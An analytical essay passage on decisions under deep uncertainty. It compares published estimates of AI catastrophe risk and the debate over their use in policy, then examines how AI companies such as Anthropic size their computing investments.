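When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Several researchers responded with estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, whose doubts about alignment methods are described above, put it at more than 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

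Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some people think the second remark makes the first worthless, while others think anyone who has to act needs a number anyway.

### Published estimates

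The most elaborate attempt to get a better number is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

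| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge, since one had the knowledge and the other had the forecasting skill. They did not, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

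Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so past accuracy does not show which group to believe about the risk of catastrophe. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did, which is a reason to discount their views on its speed, but they could still be right about the danger.

The best recent figures come from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. The first two rows below are from Insider.gr, relaying Bloomberg, and the others are from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

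| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The order of the two groups reverses for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters doubt that such an event would grow into a global catastrophe, and some participants said that early disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

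Estimates also depend on who answers and what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counting as catastrophic. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the 1,321 who answered gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was higher for a version of the question limited to loss of control, even though that is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a similar question among the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

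Even close agreement between estimates may mean little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, including published polls. A planner who saw only the models' answers would wrongly conclude that experts agree.

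### The argument that the numbers are empty

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using these probabilities. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to private companies using them. But a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could provide one.

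A forecaster can reason from past cases, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. The forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases, and choosing one always takes some judgement. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented in 2015, but forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from treaties. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can learn from these whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

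A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it. The nearest attempts are brain-based estimates of when AGI will arrive, which do not cover loss of control.

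The remaining method is subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the tournament forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. A forecaster's good track record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an event so unlike them, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it.

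Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record cannot show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. The exaggerator loses about 0.0025 points on average on those events, or 0.000025 averaged over all events. Luck moves the average score over *N* forecasts by about √(0.1/*N*), so detecting the gap takes around a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

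The calculation is correct on its assumptions, but a footnote shows that it treats the two forecasters as predicting different events. If they predicted the same events, their scores would be identical on 99 questions out of 100 and most of the luck would cancel. By my rough arithmetic, that would reduce the number of questions needed to about 100,000, of which about 1,000 would have true probabilities below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million chances, probably none will happen, and the chance of that would be only 5% if the forecasts were right. So testers can catch people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but doing well on 300 unlikely floods and coups would not show that someone is good at forecasting AI.

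Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates, because they reward a forecaster with a wide range of estimates for reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report 3.4%, although their middle estimate is 0.1%. The worry about selection is fair, but the point about the mean seems weaker to me, because the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected value.

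### The case for giving a number anyway

Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader cannot tell whether negligible means one in a hundred or one in a million. They also report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%. They take this as evidence that numbers communicate badly. I think it is better evidence for using numbers, since without the 15% nobody would have known that she and the experts meant such different things by optimism.

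Giving probabilities as numbers also lets other people check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance that AI will help somebody shut down a national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried".

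Putting a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe makes forecasters only partly accountable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Survival provides some evidence. If three years pass without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and everyone is still alive, the odds shift by a factor of 3.3 from a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of catastrophe towards one who gave 1%. But a decade of survival shifts the odds between forecasts of 10% and 1% by a factor of only 1.1. The most commonly quoted estimates are therefore almost untestable, except through the nearer events that the same people predict.

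Freitas-Groff argues in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that reference classes for an AI catastrophe exist. He collects many and treats them as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust. Together they give a chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

His highest estimates are based on what happens to other species when a more intelligent one appears. One measure in this class, which includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, is 67%. Asteroids, supernovas, engineered plagues and other threats that people have studied give at most 0.056%. Past inventions that seemed threatening give 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on how he counts them.

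The estimate for inventions shows how much judgement goes into these figures. None of the inventions caused extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff begins with a mathematical prior equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After *n* safe inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 6.25% for seven inventions and 0.62% for eighty. Another standard prior, which counts one of each, gives 11% for seven inventions. He admits that the result depends heavily on the prior. No prior can fix the problem that nobody would be here to record an extinction if one had occurred.

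Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its preferred comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or a low number. He also concludes from the spread that the risk is not so tiny that only an enormous stake could make it matter, and that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. Both conclusions seem right, but a range whose top is about 1,700 times its bottom does little to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the evidence cannot support any particular figure.

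The Bayesian objection is more fundamental because it applies to the whole idea of grading uncertainty by level. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government could spend $10 billion on a testing programme that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that it values the damage from the catastrophe at $100 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the programme is worth $10 trillion × *p*, so it pays for itself when *p* is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures and turns the programme down is acting as if *p* were lower. On this view, a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one, and only hides it from people who might challenge it.

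In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that a person whose betting odds do not behave like probabilities will accept bets that lose whatever happens. Someone willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a treaty is signed, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not, will pay $120 for a certain $100. If rational people must therefore have probabilities for everything, deep uncertainty just means that the evidence is weak. In that case, a planner's probability may soon change, and more research is perhaps worth funding, but the planner should still use the probability.

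I think the objection is right that inaction is a choice with consequences, but it does not show that the choice implies a precise probability. Turning down the programme implies only that *p* is below 0.1%, and if the government doubts the programme would work, it doesn't imply even that. The betting argument also assumes that a person has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket. Someone who will buy at $20 or less, sell at $80 or more, and do neither in between can't be trapped this way.

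Forecasters may also fail to list some possible outcomes. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) tried to catalogue everything that could cause a global catastrophe, and one member commented that "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect". Bayesian theory doesn't specify how much probability to reserve for outcomes missing from the list.

### Using a range instead of one number

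The person who will buy at $20 and sell at $80 is using imprecise probabilities, which came up earlier in the defence of robust plans. They keep every probability distribution they think fits the evidence, and prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

If a government takes the estimates of the middle half of the tournament's AI experts, from 0.25% to 12%, as its range, the testing programme has a net value of between $15 billion and $1,190 billion. The programme is better than doing nothing across the whole range, so the government should fund it without deciding which expert is right. If halting the largest AI training runs for a period would cost $500 billion and also remove a tenth of the risk, it would pay for itself only when *p* is above 5%. Its net value runs from a loss of $475 billion to a gain of $700 billion, so the range is too wide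 to show whether a halt is worthwhile.

A known drawback of this approach is that it can leave two options unranked, which is different from a tie. If a halt costing $500 billion were exactly as good as doing nothing, making it $1 billion cheaper would make it the better option. A halt costing $499 billion is clearly better than one costing $500 billion, but the probability range still doesn't determine whether it is better than doing nothing.

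Leaving options unranked can also lead to poor combinations of choices. In an example based on one by the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet wins $15 if a treaty is signed and loses $10 if it is not, and another bet does the reverse. Someone whose probability for the treaty ranges from 20% to 80% can't rank either bet against declining it, so they may decline both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

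A planner can add a rule for breaking the deadlock, but reasonable rules give different answers. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss at the worst probability in the range. At 12%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $12 trillion and the halt has one of $11.3 trillion, so under this rule the government should order the halt. Another cautious rule is to leave things as they are unless a change is better at every probability in the range, which rules out the halt. The planner still has to judge which rule to use, and a single figure of 3% would have hidden that.

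### Which decisions depend on the number

An estimate of the risk supports the testing programme only if it is above 0.1%, and the halt only if it is above 5%.

| Estimate | Risk | Testing programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff, lowest prior (to 2070) | 0.01% | No | No |
| Sceptics in the 2023 follow-up | 0.12% | Barely | No |
| Tournament superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Yes | No |
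| Tournament AI experts, median | 3% | Yes | No |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey, median | 5% | Yes | On the line |
| Tournament AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Freitas-Groff, highest prior (to 2070) | 17% | Yes | Yes |
| Concerned group in the 2023 follow-up | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The eightfold gap between the median superforecaster and the median AI expert, which persisted through months of the tournament, changes neither decision, because at both medians the testing programme is justified and the halt is not. The programme is unjustified only at the lowest prior and perhaps at the estimates of superforecasters who put the risk close to zero. Whether the halt is justified depends on which estimate is right, and the disagreement there is largely among AI experts themselves.

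Narayanan and Kapoor would decide differently. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The testing programme costs $10 billion and gains nothing if there is no risk, so it fails their test unless it also does some ordinary good, such as catching security flaws. Their rule therefore rejects any policy that would not be worthwhile at the lowest estimates. A reader of their essay asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. If the estimates really are uninformative, I can't see why only the low end of the range should count. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is much more persuasive against the halt than against a testing programme.

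The thresholds depend on quantities as uncertain as the risk. If the testing programme removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, it is justified only when the risk is above 1%, which is higher than the median superforecaster's estimate. Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to estimate what a measure would change, which they can't do from a probability of doom alone. Some estimates may already assume that companies and governments will take precautions, while Williams's 70% explicitly assumes that they won't, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with his.

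The value placed on the loss matters even more. If extinction counts as a thousand times worse than a $100 trillion loss, because it also prevents all future lives, a risk of only 0.005% justifies the halt, and every figure in the table is high enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that he exists. The two sides then disagree about how to value extinction rather than how likely it is, so better forecasts can't settle the dispute.

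In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the risk of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, though the comparison is rough because they are for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For someone who accepts the threshold, the survey suggests that how fast AI is progressing is a more useful question than whose estimate is right, and governments can track that progress over the next few years.

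## How much an AI company should invest

A government can watch how fast AI progresses before it decides whether to halt large training runs, but an AI company has to decide how much to invest sooner. Data centres take one or two years to build, so the company must reserve computing capacity before it knows how much its customers will want or how good its next system will be. Courtney and colleagues devised their four levels of uncertainty for corporate decisions like this one and give advice for each level.

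### Postures and moves

A company's posture is its general attitude to an uncertain market. Shapers try to push the industry towards a structure that suits them. Adapters accept the industry as it is and try to react faster than their competitors. Companies that reserve the right to play make small investments that bring better information, lower costs or useful relationships, and put off the main decision until they know more.

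Companies carry out a posture through their moves. A big bet, such as a new factory, makes a lot of money in some futures and loses a lot in others. An option, such as a pilot trial, costs little at first and lets the company expand or withdraw later. A no-regrets move, such as cutting costs, pays off whatever happens.

| Level | How to compare strategies | Typical strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a clear-enough future | One forecast | Adapt, through no-regrets moves |
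| 2: alternate futures | Value each outcome and weight it by its probability | Bet on making one outcome likelier, or buy options that work in either |
| 3: a range of futures | Four or five scenarios, without expected values | Run trials and build an organisation that can react quickly |
| 4: true ambiguity | Work out what would have to be true for the investment to pay | Persuade others to follow a common plan, or adapt |

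At level 2, for example, a paper maker may build a mill long before demand recovers, to deter rivals from building theirs. At level 3, a telecommunications company considering a $1 billion cable network in the early 1990s could start with trials, since nobody could forecast the demand for interactive television.

Options are less reliable at level 4. Oil companies bought small positions in China in the 1970s, believing this reserved the right to play, but Courtney and colleagues warn that such positions may only reserve "the right to lose". They advise keeping them cheap and reviewing them at least every six months. They also think shaping the market can be safer at level 4 than at level 2 or 3, because nobody knows the best strategy and a credible company can persuade other companies to follow its own. Netscape did this for internet browsers without spending much. An AI company can't shape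 its market so cheaply, because it can't offer a product without chips.

### Ordering chips for an unknown year

Suppose a company has $9 billion of annual revenue and must order next year's capacity today. Demand could grow threefold, to $27 billion, or tenfold, to $90 billion. The cost assumptions come from a simplified model that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Half of the capacity trains new models and half serves customers, and each dollar spent on serving customers supports three dollars of revenue. A dollar of total capacity therefore supports $1.50 of revenue. The company would need to order $18 billion of capacity for threefold growth or $60 billion for tenfold growth.

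| Order | Profit if demand grows threefold | Profit if demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| $60 billion | Loss of $33 billion | $30 billion |

The large order has the higher expected value only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two-thirds, because each dollar spent on unused capacity is lost, while each dollar of capacity the company lacks costs it only 50 cents of profit. A company that thought the two outcomes equally likely should place the small order. A company that could not state the odds might order $32 billion to minimise its largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible result. That shortfall would be $14 billion in either case.

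Neither calculation allows for bankruptcy. The $33 billion loss is larger than the company's revenue for the year, and contracts often run for several years. Amodei described the same risk on a larger scale. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of capacity starting at the end of 2027 and had revenue of only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it. Growth of fivefold a year instead of tenfold would bankrupt it.

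The company could also buy an option on the extra $42 billion of capacity. Suppose a supplier will hold that capacity for a non-refundable fee of 10%, or $4.2 billion. The company orders $18 billion outright, pays the fee, and takes the rest only if customers appear. It then earns $4.8 billion in the threefold year and $25.8 billion in the tenfold year. This is the best plan whenever the chance of tenfold growth is between 20% and 90%. For any fee below $14 billion, a third of the price of the capacity, the option is the best plan at some odds.

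A year's profit doesn't show whether the order was right. In a tenfold year, the company with the small order could move all its chips from research to serving customers. It would earn $36 billion, more than the $30 billion from the correct order, but it would have no new AI model to sell the next year. Amodei draws the same conclusion from his model, in which a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it.

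### What company leaders say about the trade-off

Amodei says Anthropic bought enough computing capacity for strong growth, but not for another year of tenfold growth. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he suggested some competitors were taking on too much risk.

Others worry more about investing too little. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk for his company than having too much.

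Zuckerberg and Amodei could agree about the future of AI and still give these different answers, because Meta's advertising business could absorb a loss that would destroy Anthropic. That explanation does not work for OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts, not filed with regulators, in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Altman must therefore either be more confident about demand than Amodei or expect investors to keep covering the losses.

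### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Anthropic has mostly done better than it expected. In December 2025, Amodei did not know whether its revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He seems to have meant annualized revenue, since the company's actual revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion. Its annualized revenue had reached $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Projections that investors saw in 2025 had Anthropic breaking even in 2028, according to Fortune, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

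The company's caution left it short of computing power in late 2025, and it limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. It then signed dozens of contracts with suppliers ranging from former cryptocurrency miners to the largest technology companies. Even so, it had to buy $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term capacity in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

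Growth then slowed. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, and the operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the third-quarter growth rate, revenue would multiply by 4.6 in a year, compared with 34 at the second-quarter rate. The third-quarter rate is close to the fivefold annual growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had ordered for tenfold growth.

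OpenAI lowered its spending plans. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. Press reports in February 2026, based on unnamed sources, said it was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% from the year before.

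### One order, several levels of uncertainty

Demand in the current or next quarter is close to level 1. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic forecast $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was 6% higher. Profit was much harder to predict because it is a small difference between revenue and costs, which are both large. The forecast was $559 million, and the result was $974 million.

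Demand a year or two ahead, when the capacity arrives, is a level 3 range. Growth of 4.6-fold and 34-fold in consecutive quarters shows how wide that range is. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said it was difficult to predict how much computing power the company would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

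Competition looks more like level 2. Amodei expects three or perhaps four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, because entering it costs so much. Anthropic will either be one of them or not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the company's stock-market prospectus to mean that its plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Analysts could put rough probabilities on such outcomes, but they would have to include the possibility that cheap models become good enough for most customers and nobody earns much.

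Estimating the returns if AGI arrives is a level 4 problem. On the podcast, Amodei gave one exception to his forecast that a few companies would earn steady profits. If AI models could build new models by themselves, that ability might spread through the economy until no company had a lasting advantage. He said he did not know what would happen then. A company that built the first AGI might earn trillions, or its product might be nearly free a year later.

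Courtney advises working backwards at this level. In *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the financial crisis, he gives the example of a $10 million laboratory for a new drug. Nobody can calculate the laboratory's return, but an analyst can work out what the drug would have to achieve to earn 15%, and then check whether that would make it an average success or the most successful launch in history.

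The same method works for Anthropic's contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, and $451.6 billion of that falls before the end of 2030. This averages $106 billion a year, about 1.6 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. Revenue also has to cover staff and other costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in just over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $220 billion a year. Its own forecast for 2028 is $190–200 billion, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

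So anyone who approves of the contracts has to believe that revenue will roughly triple and stay there, which is far less growth than Anthropic has had in any recent year. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes an analyst who says no company has grown this fast before, so comparisons with past companies don't help much. The other half of the obligations falls after 2030. AGI may have arrived by then, and no revenue forecast for those years deserves much trust.

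### How fast businesses absorb AI

Revenue for the rest of the decade depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. Amodei expects adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology but not instant. He compares AI with the polio vaccine, which still has not reached everyone after decades, though he expects AI to spread more easily. He finds it hard to imagine AI companies not earning trillions of dollars before 2030.

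Amodei's hunch is that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could exist in 2026 or 2027. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that anyone who believes this should already be buying trillions of dollars of capacity, because the geniuses could start their own companies if existing firms were slow to hire them. Amodei replied that if the geniuses arrived a year late, the buyer would go bankrupt before the geniuses could earn anything.

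Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics" who may accept that AGI is close but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. Factories and robots take time to build, regulators and workers may resist, and companies must reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Economists call this last delay the productivity J-curve, because output per worker can stall or dip before it rises. The *Observer* article adds that large firms are slow to trust an AI system with important work because the company using it is responsible for its mistakes.

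Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. According to the same Observer article, many of the businesses its author works with have a handful of AI agents and some basic uses that older models could handle, but little or no infrastructure for running more important systems. This is one writer's experience, not a survey. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times what it was a year earlier, so customers are buying, but many may not yet be using AI for their most important work.

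A J-curve and a passing fashion would both look like this at first. The difference matters a great deal to AI companies because, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, customers can stop buying at any time while the companies must keep paying for computing. If AI has not raised customers' earnings by 2028, many of them will have good reason to cut back just as more of the new capacity arrives.

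### Whether the spending is evidence about AGI

Sarma and colleagues treat large technology companies' investments as an implicit forecast of transformative AI. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. By early 2026, the biggest companies were spending more than 600 times as much every year. But Sarma and colleagues also note that a company may spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a rival developed transformative AI first, or because it has few other attractive uses for its money.

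A company's spending is useful evidence that it expects AGI only if it would have spent less without that expectation. Anthropic's contracts don't meet this condition, because a tripling of revenue would pay for them and ordinary business software could plausibly bring that in. If anything, the contracts understate what Amodei believes, because fear of bankruptcy keeps his orders below his expectations. Fear of losing to a rival has the opposite effect, leading companies to spend more than their expectations justify, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each fear affects total spending.

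Larger orders would be better evidence of what buyers expect. Amodei roughly estimated that the industry is building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this triples each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. This is only an extrapolation so far, but binding contracts on that scale would show that the buyers expect something close to AGI, because it is hard to see who would pay that much without it.

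### Do AI companies follow the advice?

In the 1997 article, Courtney and his co-authors thought level 4 problems were rare. In the later interview, he said that most important decisions sit at levels 3 and 4, and that the crisis had changed people's perception of uncertainty more than uncertainty itself. The first statement covered all strategy problems and the second only the important ones, so they don't quite contradict each other. But they differ enough to suggest that estimates of how common each level is depend on the mood of the time. The later statement fits AI companies' largest decisions better.

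Anthropic uses all three kinds of move. Its software can spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This flexibility, like that of the power plants in the 1997 article that can switch between gas and oil, is useful in almost any future. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, work as an option because Anthropic can largely cancel them on 90 days' notice. However, SpaceX can also end them, possibly before the replacement capacity is ready.

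Most of the money is in big bets. About 80% of the obligations in an earlier, confidential filing were payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), citing Reuters. The company can't change much about contracts like these at a six-monthly review. Some terms also get worse when the company is already in trouble. Anthropic may pay Broadcom, which supplies its chips, partly in notes that carry 9% interest, and the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions.

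Courtney and colleagues would probably want more options, but suppliers have little reason to sell them cheaply during a shortage. In the worked example, the company should refuse to pay more for an option than a third of the price of the extra capacity, and suppliers who can find another buyer for every chip may well ask for more. Federal Express faced a similar choice when it started. Leasing aircraft would have limited its losses but brought it under restrictive regulations, so it bought its own, nearly went bankrupt within two years and then changed the industry. The example is encouraging partly because Federal Express survived, and companies that made the same kind of bet and failed seldom become case studies.

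Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying for one $63 billion batch of leased equipment, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system. A company that counts only its own possible losses will therefore tend to order more than if it had to bear all the losses itself.

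## Signs that a question lies in deep uncertainty

An AI company's order for chips depends on several forecasts, and some deserve far more trust than others. The same is true of the other five questions. The reasons are similar in each case, and they suggest six tests planners can run before deciding whether to use a probability in their calculations.

### Is there a record to check?

The first thing to check is whether forecasts of the same kind, over a similar period, can already be compared with outcomes. About twenty independent ones are enough to be useful. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time, that forecaster still has a better than even chance of getting at least four out of five forecasts right. With twenty forecasts, the chance of getting at least eighteen right is only about 4%, so the overconfidence will probably show.

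It is harder to decide which questions count as the same kind. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone may be very good at predicting scores on MMLU, an exam-style AI test covering 57 subjects, and still be bad at predicting AGI.

For other technical risks, analysts can partly test experts' judgement. The Dutch environmental assessment agency's catalogue of methods, RIVM/MNP (2004), describes a protocol by Cooke and Goossens, who also wrote a European guide to expert judgement on nuclear accidents. Experts answer extra questions whose answers the analysts already know, and the analysts can then give more weight to those who do well. This would work for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. It would not work for AGI, because the extra questions would have to resemble the real one, and nobody knows the answers to any questions like that.

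The next test is to have each party list the past cases it would count before anyone calculates a rate. If the lists lead to similar rates, the parties have a usable reference class. For an AI catastrophe, the proposed classes gave rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. People who worry about AI tend to start from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, while sceptics tend to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both are reasonable readings of history, and history doesn't show which one applies to AI.

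### Do the models agree?

One sign of deep uncertainty is that two or more models fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts for the date that matters differ by more than the error range within each model. Better estimates of the numbers in any one model then won't help much. For METR's time horizons, the gap between trends was about equal to the error range within each trend at twelve months, and larger after that.

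Sometimes people disagree about what the data show. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that apparent sudden jumps in AI abilities may come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of solving the whole problem goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who marks only the final answer sees a sudden jump, while someone who marks each step sees steady progress. They would give different advice about how much warning to expect before a dangerous ability appears.

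This test needs several independent models, which AGI forecasting still lacks. If only one team has modelled a question, the lack of conflicting results does not show that the question is free of deep uncertainty.

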